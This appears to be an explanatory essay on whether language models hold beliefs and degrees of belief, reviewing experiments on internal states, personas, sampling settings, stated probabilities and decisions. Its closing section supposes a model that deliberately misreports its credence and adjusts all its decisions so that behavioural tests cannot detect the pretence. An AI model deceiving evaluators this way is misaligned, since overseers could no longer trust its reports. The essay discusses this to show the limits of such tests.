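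Other philosophers explain how the outputs could have meaning even if the model has no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald show how even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning to the intentions with which people designed the system. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a fiction. On the first two views, an output could be true or false just as a sign reading "Thin ice" can be, though the sign believes nothing. Rejecting the meaninglessness argument therefore doesn't show that a model believes what it writes.

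### Looking inside the model

Representationalists ask whether a model has internal states that function as beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The states must be capable of being true or false, they must have effects, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must mostly be true of them. The Smallville residents, whose language of thought is English according to the pair, meet these conditions rather easily, because the sentences in their files are true or false and help determine what they do.

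Without such a file, researchers have to look for beliefs among the model's internal activity. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) is about what would make an internal state count as a belief. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues follow Herrmann and Levinstein in treating beliefs as states that guide behaviour. They tested a proposed indicator of consciousness but don't claim to have tested for consciousness itself.

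In the experiment, the researchers gave a model a false answer to a question and then asked it the question. For example, they told it that the capital of France was New York and then asked what the capital was. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer. Sometimes the researchers attributed the false claim to an encyclopaedia and sometimes to an anonymous Reddit post. In other versions, they told the model to trust its own knowledge or to treat the user as authoritative.

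To see which answer was dominant inside the model, they copied its internal state at each layer and each step of its reasoning into a separate run. There the copied state took the place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, the state scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The *belief dominance* of an answer is its average score:

BD = (number of states that score 1) / (number of steps × number of layers)

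A model with 80 layers that reasons for 200 steps has 16,000 states. If 4,000 of them score 1 for Paris and 6,000 for New York, Paris has a dominance of 0.25 and New York a higher dominance of 0.375.

In Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, the prompts changed which answer was dominant, and dominance predicted the final answer. Amplifying one of the two answers inside the model steered the final answer to it between 66.7 and 85.4 per cent of the time. The models could also learn from examples to predict their own dominance scores, often well above chance.

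The steering result is good evidence that these internal states help cause the answer, which a correlation alone wouldn't show, but it is weaker evidence that the states are beliefs. A state that brings New York to mind may be part of the thought that New York is *not* the capital, although averaging over the whole run reduces the effect of passing mentions. And a model told to treat the user as authoritative may answer "New York" out of obedience, as the walker might call the ice safe because her employer told her to. Dominance might then track what the model is about to say, whether or not the model takes that answer to be true.

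A multi-track test could help distinguish these possibilities. If amplifying New York also led the model to book a transatlantic flight for a Londoner who wanted to visit the French capital, the amplified state would look much more like a belief. A representationalist would take that result to show that the state plays the right role, while a dispositionalist would be satisfied with the booking and the answer, whatever produced them.

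### One list or many?

So far "the model" has been ambiguous between the *weights*, which are the numbers developers train, and the chatbot in a single conversation. Companies use the same weights in a great many conversations at once. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the weights don't change while people are using a chatbot, although it can use information from the current conversation. If one father says that his ice is two centimetres thick, the chatbot will rely on this for the rest of their conversation but not in any other. The response "It's two centimetres thick" therefore belongs on the list for that conversation, while "Paris is the capital of France" belongs on the lists for nearly all of them.

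Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers differ between conversations with the same weights. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about a case several times, such as whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict decisions made after another, but less well than they predicted decisions made after the same reasoning. So the conversations share many of their dispositions, but not all.

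Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to something tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the weights or a piece of hardware. He attributes *quasi-beliefs* to it, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, and leaves open whether these are real beliefs. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process one conversation in New York, then Texas, then California, while each chip also works on many others. A list of one chip's responses would therefore mix parts of unrelated conversations.

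Chalmers's thread can continue even if the company switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think that a switch brings in a new mind. As a model processes text, it stores internal states that it uses to produce later words, and a different model can't use them. In one of their examples, a model has to write a line that rhymes with "grab it" and has already selected "rabbit" internally before it starts the line. A replacement model that is given only the opening words, "His hunger", might finish with "habit". But the father's remark about the ice is in the transcript, so the replacement will probably go on warning him. A switch can therefore remove some dispositions and leave others in place, and a dispositionalist who considers the stored states irrelevant has some reason to say that a single believer about the ice persists through the switch.

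Jonathan Birch denies that anything in the conversation lasts long enough to have beliefs. He thinks that the successive steps of processing have too little in common, and that the lasting character is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character is a plausible holder of beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that when Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate links to its earlier processing.

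Beckmann and Butlin also propose a candidate that spans conversations. They define a *persona* as a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. Long conversations about a model's inner life can move it into a different persona, which claims to be conscious. In a small experiment with the model Qwen 3 32B, they altered only the stored states from the model's earlier turns in such a conversation, moving them towards the assistant persona. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a single internal change can affect many responses together.

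Suppose one model gets the same description of a pond in 100 conversations, and a user then asks it ten questions in each. In 70 conversations, every answer fits the belief that the ice will hold, and in the other 30, none does. The assistant persona is active in 80 of the conversations, and the answers fit the belief in 68 of those. Another persona is active in the remaining 20, and the answers fit the belief in two of them.

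| Whose dispositions? | Number of subjects | Answers that fit the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 70% |
| Each conversation | 100 | 100% in 70 of them, 0% in 30 |
| Each persona, across conversations | 2 | 85% for the assistant, 10% for the other |

With a cutoff of 75 per cent, the weights don't believe that the ice will hold, but the assistant does, and so do 70 of the conversations. These results differ even though all three rows use the same answers. To calculate a response probability, we therefore have to decide whose responses to count, how to weight them and how to divide them into units. We didn't have to decide this for the walker, because all her responses came from one body.

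Here we predict answers better by treating each conversation as a separate subject, since each conversation is perfectly consistent. But we can always make subjects more consistent by dividing them further, until each answer has its own believer. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by requiring that an interpretation not divide the system too finely, though what counts as too finely is also a matter of degree.

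Pretence causes a further difficulty. A model playing Charles Darwin may deny having heard of DNA, but it would be a mistake to treat this denial as a sign of what the model believes. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that such roles leave a model's internal representations of what is true largely intact, while a deeper change of persona alters them more broadly. A dispositionalist who doesn't want to appeal to internal representations can still ask what the model would say about DNA if the user ended the role-play.

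## Can a language model's degrees of belief be read off its outputs?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how sure a language model is that ten centimetres of ice will hold a walker. She can ask the model how likely it is and take the percentage it states. She can ask "Will the ice hold?" in a hundred new conversations and count the yeses. Or she can look up the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes" just before it answers.

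In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe these as the three main ways researchers assign credences to language models. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If a model states a confidence of 75 per cent, the first method gives it a credence of 0.75. If it names Fincher in 40 of 100 conversations and other directors in the rest, the second method gives it a credence of about 0.4. The third method uses the probability of the token "True" when the model is asked whether the claim is true or false.

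The third reading has no counterpart for people. A neighbour needed hundreds of icy mornings to learn the walker's response probability to within a few per cent, and the walker's answers influenced one another. A language model calculates the probability of each one-word answer before giving it, and a fresh conversation usually contains nothing from the last one. The problem of measuring a response probability therefore nearly disappears, but we still need a reason to think that this probability is a credence.

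### One setting, three frequencies

In its last step, a language model gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities. If the score of token k is xₖ, its probability is

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / (e^(x₁/T) + … + e^(x_N/T))

where N is the number of tokens and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user can choose. The program then draws a token in a lottery weighted by these probabilities.

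Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and "yes" has a probability of 0.7 when T is 1. The odds in favour of "yes" are then 7 to 3. At temperature T they become (7/3) to the power 1/T, so the share of yeses changes as follows:

| Temperature | Odds of "yes" against "no" | Share of yeses over many samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

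The weights and the prompt are the same in every row. With a frequency cutoff of 75 per cent, the model would believe the ice will hold when it is sampled at a temperature of 0.5, but not when it is sampled at 1. It is hard to accept that a user can make the model more confident that the ice will hold just by changing how the program selects words.

Other settings have similar effects. In *top-p sampling*, the program draws only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If p is 0.6, "yes" is the only token in the group, so the model outputs it every time.

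Keeling and Street think there may be a way to keep the user's choice of settings from distorting the output frequencies. Developers usually train a model at a temperature of 1, so the probabilities at that setting are the ones it learnt. If we also set p to 1, no token is excluded from sampling, and the frequencies follow the learnt probabilities.

Picking out one frequency doesn't connect it to a credence. A person with a credence of 0.7 who wants to be right should say yes every time, and a model might do the same. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, though models with extra training on a narrow task often do. Neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction on the questions it used. If frontier models are as consistent on questions they are unsure about, their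 answers will nearly always agree, and the frequency will hardly distinguish a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.95.

Stated probabilities are also sampled, so a model that writes "95%" might have written "90%" in another conversation. Keeling and Street therefore argue that no single report can directly indicate a credence. A cluster of reports between 93 and 97 per cent is better evidence, but the cluster also depends on the sampling settings.

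### Yes, sure and probably

Using the token probabilities directly avoids the lottery but raises a different problem. A credence is about a proposition, such as that the ice will hold, whereas a token probability is about a piece of text. Keeling and Street look for a rule that leads from one to the other. Suppose that, when someone asks whether the ice will hold, the next token has these probabilities:

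- "Yes": 0.60
- "Sure": 0.10
- "No": 0.15
- "Probably": 0.12
- anything else, such as "triangle": 0.03

The simplest rule equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.60. But "Sure" also affirms that the ice will hold, so we might add the two and get 0.70. Then again, "triangle" has nothing to do with the ice. If we count only the tokens that affirm or deny, the credence is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15) ≈ 0.82

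This leaves out "Probably", which is surely relevant to how confident the model is. We can't add its probability of 0.12 to the total for the affirmative answers, because someone who says "probably" is less sure than someone who says "yes". The word expresses a degree of confidence, and the token also has a probability. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two scales into one number.

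A model can also give "Yes" different probabilities after two questions that mean the same thing, such as "Will the ice hold?" and "Is it true that the ice will hold?" A rule for reading degrees of belief off these probabilities would have to specify which wording to use or how to average over all of them.

One could choose whichever reading of the outputs is best calibrated. Calibration makes a number useful to people who rely on it, but a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person, without having those credences itself. People can also hold credences that are badly calibrated. Kumaran (2026) questions even the assumption that a stated confidence is an estimate of being right, and argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it follows the model's commitment to its answer more closely.

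Keeling and Street conclude that researchers mean their claims about credences literally. They think language models may well have credences, but they find the existing evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, the three methods may not detect them.

### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Keeling and Street's doubts apply to each reading alone. Smolin and Wilder instead treat every output as a noisy sign of a single hidden number, as a doctor might infer an infection from a temperature, a cough and a blood test. They ask whether one such number is enough to predict how a model will respond to many different requests about the same case.

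They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each:

- a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, described by age, weight, blood pressure history and so on
- a player in a game of Werewolf who may secretly be the werewolf, with a transcript of the game so far
- a social science experiment in which one version of a survey may produce a higher average answer than another

For every case, they asked each of nine models for 16 outputs. Three were reports of how likely the claim was: a probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions with two options. One was a plain question, such as whether to test the patient for kidney disease. The remaining 12 specified what was at stake, in three ways that should lead to the same choice. For example:

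- Test the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent.
- Accept a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
- Decide whether to test, given that missing the disease is nine times as bad as testing a healthy patient.

The bet is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent. The same calculation applies to the costs. Smolin and Wilder also used versions with thresholds of 5, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

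They call the hidden number z. It lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, that the player is the werewolf, or that the first version of the survey produces the higher average. They assume that the probability a model states varies around z. For a decision, they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as testing the patient, and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that it does so when its hidden number is z. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The number β, which must be positive, determines how sharply Pr(a = 1 | z) changes with z, and α shifts the curve left or right.

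Suppose α is 4.4 and β is 2. When z is 0.1, logit(z) is about −2.2, so the right-hand side is 0 and the model tests the patient half the time. It tests about 18 per cent of the time when z is 0.05 and about 84 per cent when z is 0.2. If α were 22 and β were 10, the model would still test half the time at 0.1, but it would almost never test at 0.05 and almost always test at 0.2.

The midpoint is the value of z at which α + β · logit(z) equals 0, so its logit is −α/β. Smolin and Wilder call it the decision threshold. It is different from the border between belief and uncertainty. A model that tests half of the patients for whom z is 0.1 presumably doesn't believe that they are ill. It tests them because missing a disease is worse than doing an unnecessary test. If z is 0.15 for some patient, a model that follows its instructions will test him when the threshold is 5 or 10 per cent but not when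 it is 20 or 33.3 per cent, although its degree of belief is the same throughout.

The model's response frequency isn't its degree of belief either. In the first example, a z of 0.2 corresponded to testing 84 per cent of the time. The walker's credence likewise differed from her probability of crossing.

### How well one number predicts

For each model and each kind of case, Smolin and Wilder used some of the cases to estimate α and β for every decision. In cases not used for these estimates, they then inferred z from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

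They scored the predictions with a *concordance index*. This is the share of pairs, each with one patient the model decided to test and one it didn't, in which the prediction gave the tested patient the higher chance of a test. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their outputs. The weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions usually moved in the right direction as z rose, but gradually and with a lot of noise, whereas the strong models' decisions came close to a clean switch at a threshold.

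Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions, and neither did allowing more complicated curves. For strong models, the predictions were also accurate for kinds of request not used to estimate the curves. For example, Smolin and Wilder could estimate the curves from cost and threshold questions about Werewolf and social science, then predict bets about kidney disease. For weak models, such predictions were considerably worse.

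Researchers who want a model's degree of belief would prefer not to ask 16 questions. So Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the stated probability alone with predictions from all the outputs except the one they were predicting. If the full set scores 0.90 and the stated probability alone scores 0.87, the stated probability captures

(0.87 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.925

or about 93 per cent of the improvement over guessing. For the best models, the real figure was over 90 per cent. A single stated probability was a poorer guide to what the weak models did.

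Strong and weak models also differ in how they respond to the three ways of describing the stakes. A model that follows its instructions should switch at the same z whether the prompt mentions a threshold, a bet or the penalty for an error. Weak models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. These *framing effects* largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the ones in the instructions.

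A model may have a degree of belief even if framing affects its responses. Someone who dislikes gambling may refuse a bet on the ice at odds that her credence makes favourable, yet how sure she is may still affect which bets she refuses. Smolin and Wilder take a similar view of the weaker models. A model's responses may all vary with the same hidden number even if the model doesn't convert that number into a probability and apply the rule in the prompt.

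A model's degree of belief can also change while it reasons. In Smolin and Wilder's comparison of conversations, the reasoning a model had written accounted for only about half of the variation in its stated probabilities for a case. If a model's answers average 0.2 in one conversation and 0.6 in another with different reasoning, a researcher who pools equal numbers of answers from each will report 0.4, which is not the average for either conversation. But a single answer may also differ somewhat from the average for its own conversation.

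The comparison also helps with an objection to the main result. Imagine a hospital with two unrelated programs, one that prints a patient's risk of kidney disease and one that recommends tests. If both are accurate, an old man with diabetes will get a high number from the first and a recommendation for a test from the second. We could predict each program's output from the other's, though the two share no internal state. A language model's reports and decisions might likewise be related only because both depend on the patient's condition.

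Comparing pieces of reasoning about one patient rules out that explanation. Reports usually predicted decisions about the same patient better when both followed the same reasoning. So the reports and decisions depend on something they share besides the patient, even if it is only the written reasoning. But Smolin and Wilder made this comparison with only two models, which were not the most capable in their study.

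### Betting against a forecast

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. It compares the actions of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their apparent confidence.

The first task used a fair coin. Each model had $100 to bet, and the market put the probability of heads at 0.25. A ticket that paid a dollar on heads therefore cost 25 cents but was worth 50 cents on average, so to maximize its expected winnings, a model should bet everything on heads. Six of the seven models chose the right side in every version of this task, and several also bet exactly the right amount.

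The main experiment used questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues first measured each model's confidence, through stated or token probabilities. They then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model's bets matched its measured confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time.

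A model could treat the market's probability as new evidence, but deferring to the market doesn't explain a steady preference for the wrong side. Suppose a model's credence is 0.8 and the market's figure is 0.6. The model might reasonably move to 0.7 because other forecasters probably have information it lacks. But 0.7 is still above 0.6, so it should still bet on yes, with a smaller stake. If it adopted the market's figure completely, it would have no reason to favour either side. Yet the bets were fairly steady. When Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about how to value money, the models mostly chose the same sides as before.

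The other two experiments didn't require a model to calculate anything. In one, it answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if it was unsure. In the other, someone told it that its answer was wrong, and it could keep the answer or change it. Pal and colleagues set no exact level of confidence below which a model ought to search or change its answer. They checked only whether it did so more often when its confidence was lower. On a scale from −1 (a perfect mismatch) to 1 (a perfect match), most results were positive but well short of 1. A few were close to 0, so the measured confidence gave almost no indication of when the model would search.

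*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure when models may decline to answer. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent confident. Many models stated confidences that would have been useful for this choice, but kept answering when the penalties were high.

Pal and colleagues also compared the three readings. Calibration error is the typical gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so a lower error is better.

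| Reading | Average calibration error | Average consistency with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Stated probability | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Frequency over samples | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Token probabilities were badly calibrated but matched the models' actions better than stated probabilities did, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a number guides what a model does. The top score for sampled frequencies is less informative, because Pal and colleagues never compared them with stated probabilities on the same test. They used sampled frequencies only when challenging a model's answers, and only for the three open models, while the figure for stated probabilities comes from the betting and search experiments.

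Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action, and think both are probably partly right. The readings may fail to capture the confidence a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to act on. They also found that models became more consistent under challenge when prompted to add a percentage to their first answer. Perhaps a number the model has written can influence its later answers only within the same conversation.

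### When a decision reveals more than the report

Comparing a model's bets with its confidence requires an assumption about the model's goal, such as making as much money as possible. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) developed two tests that don't need such an assumption. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

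The first test is whether a model's decisions reflect information about the patient that its stated probability does not. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients is ill, and 30 of them are, so the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. The model diagnoses the illness in 40 of the patients. Of those 40, 20 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The diagnosed patients are therefore three times as likely to be ill as the others (50 per cent against about 17), although the model stated the same probability for all of them.

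The second test is whether decisions change in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With two options, a model should diagnose the illness at least as often when it states 0.6 as when it states 0.3. With three options, its choices should shift towards those that are relatively more attractive if the patient is ill. These changes can be gradual, because Yamin and colleagues allow for agents whose choices are partly random.

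They applied the tests to diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, and GPT-5 with very little. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but often by a small margin. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict whether patients were ill, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error by about 5 per cent on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, and by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction, six were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement, and one failed.

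We should expect small failures on the first test if stated probabilities are noisy signs of a hidden number, z. Suppose a model's z is 0.26 for one patient and 0.34 for another, but it rounds both to 0.3. If it diagnoses only the second patient, its decisions reflect a difference in z that is missing from its stated probabilities. The model need not be dishonest or incoherent for this to happen. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using z inferred from all the outputs, the decisions of the most capable models contained little further information about the truth.

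### Probabilities that don't fit together

A number can guide a model's decisions and still break the rules of probability. Suppose a model states that a patient has a 0.3 chance of heart disease. It also states that there is an even chance that he smokes, and that his chance of heart disease is 0.6 if he smokes and 0.2 if he doesn't. These figures imply that his overall chance is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

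Yamin and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found that the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was reliably better than the others, and a model that did well on the tests involving decisions could do badly on this check.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how models change their probabilities when they get evidence. They measured the *information processing gap*, which is how far a change departs from what Bayes' theorem requires. They compared several ways of having a model take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learnt.

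Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance. An example shows how that can happen. A model thinks it equally likely that the ice will hold the walker and that it won't. It then learns that a dog has crossed safely. It takes the chance of a safe crossing by the dog to be 0.9 if the ice would hold the walker and 0.1 if it wouldn't. By Bayes' theorem, its new credence should be 0.9. But dogs are light, and the second figure ought to have been 0.6, which would give

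(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

A model that moves only from 0.5 to 0.65 violates the theorem, given its own figures, but ends up much closer to the right answer. Chen and colleagues infer from their result that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are partly wrong.

For a dispositionalist, this kind of incoherence is weak evidence that a model has no degrees of belief. People's credences break the rules of probability too, and we still say that people are more confident of some things than of others. The incoherence is stronger evidence against treating any single stated number as the model's credence. If a model's figures imply both 0.3 and 0.4 for heart disease, we need a reason to prefer one of them.

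The coherence of a model's stated probabilities also depends on how a researcher collects them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. A model that can see its earlier answers can make its later ones fit them. Doing so suggests some skill with probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model had coherent degrees of belief before it gave its first answer.

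### Different models, different tests

We cannot conclude that Smolin and Wilder found coherent beliefs where Pal and colleagues found none, because their experiments differ too much.

| Study | Models | Choices | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and three small open models | Bets on future events, searches, keeping or changing an answer | An action and a single reading of confidence |
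| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout | Medical diagnoses, with the option to defer | A decision, the truth and a stated probability |
| Smolin and Wilder | Two GPT-5.6 models, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and five others | Medical tests, votes in a game, choices about experiments | Each output and a number inferred from other outputs |

No model appears in more than one of the three studies. Smolin and Wilder got their best results from newer and more capable models than those Pal and colleagues tested, and much worse results from weaker models. Greater capability may explain part of the difference, though Pal and colleagues found that strong models were sometimes less consistent than small ones.

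The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder had a model reason in writing before every output and gave it the same facts about a patient each time. Pal and colleagues had the model answer with a single letter when they read token probabilities, and showed it the market's figure only when it had to bet. A quick answer and a bet made with extra information might differ even if both were sensible.

The choice of measure may matter most. Suppose a model accepts a bet at nine to one only when z is above 0.3, although the odds are favourable whenever z is above 0.1. In their main test, Smolin and Wilder estimate the threshold from the model's earlier choices, so they can predict that it will refuse when z is 0.2. Anyone who instead compares each bet with the stated probability will record that refusal as a contradiction. Both descriptions are accurate, because the model's choices are orderly but don't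 follow from its stated probability and the payoffs in the prompt.

We can't say how much of the difference comes from the models until someone runs all three sets of tests on the same model. Until then, the results support using a stated probability as a rough guide to how a highly capable model will act on similar questions, but not assuming that a model's searches, or its response when a user objects, will reflect that probability.

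### Accurate predictions and false reports

Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that a stated probability is sincere. Imagine a model that always reports half its real degree of belief, so that it reports 0.2 when its degree of belief that a patient is ill is 0.4. Doubling the reported number recovers the real one, so the report loses no information. The model's decisions also move in the right direction as the reported number rises. It would therefore pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, which they acknowledge don't rule out deliberate misreporting.

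A researcher can also check the model's reports by setting the payoffs. If she instructs this model to test patients whose probability of disease is at least 10 per cent, it will start testing when the probability it reports reaches 5 per cent. She would notice the mismatch but couldn't be sure that the report was wrong, because the model might be reporting its degree of belief accurately and treating a missed disease as worse than the prompt specifies. As with the two walkers who had opposite tastes and opposite credences, the same choices fit more than one combination of belief and desire.

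A more careful deceiver would adjust its decisions too. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that each patient is ill but pretends that it is 0.05. It states 0.05 for each patient, picks the matching range and phrase, and makes all 13 decisions to fit. Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a z of about 0.05 and predict the model's outputs very well, but that z would describe the role the model was playing. To discover the pretence, we would need a response that the model hadn't adjusted, either in another situation or inside the program.

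Even if a model is honest, whether the number z is its credence depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish *behaviourists*, for whom a credence is a number derived from an agent's choices, from *mentalists*, for whom it is a real mental state that helps to cause those choices. z is close to what a behaviourist means. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to models generally intend the mentalist sense, and a mentalist will want to know what in the model z corresponds to. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. If belief consists only of dispositions to outward responses, the sceptic may have little left to deny. A dispositionalist who also counts feelings of doubt or surprise would need evidence that none of the 16 outputs provides.
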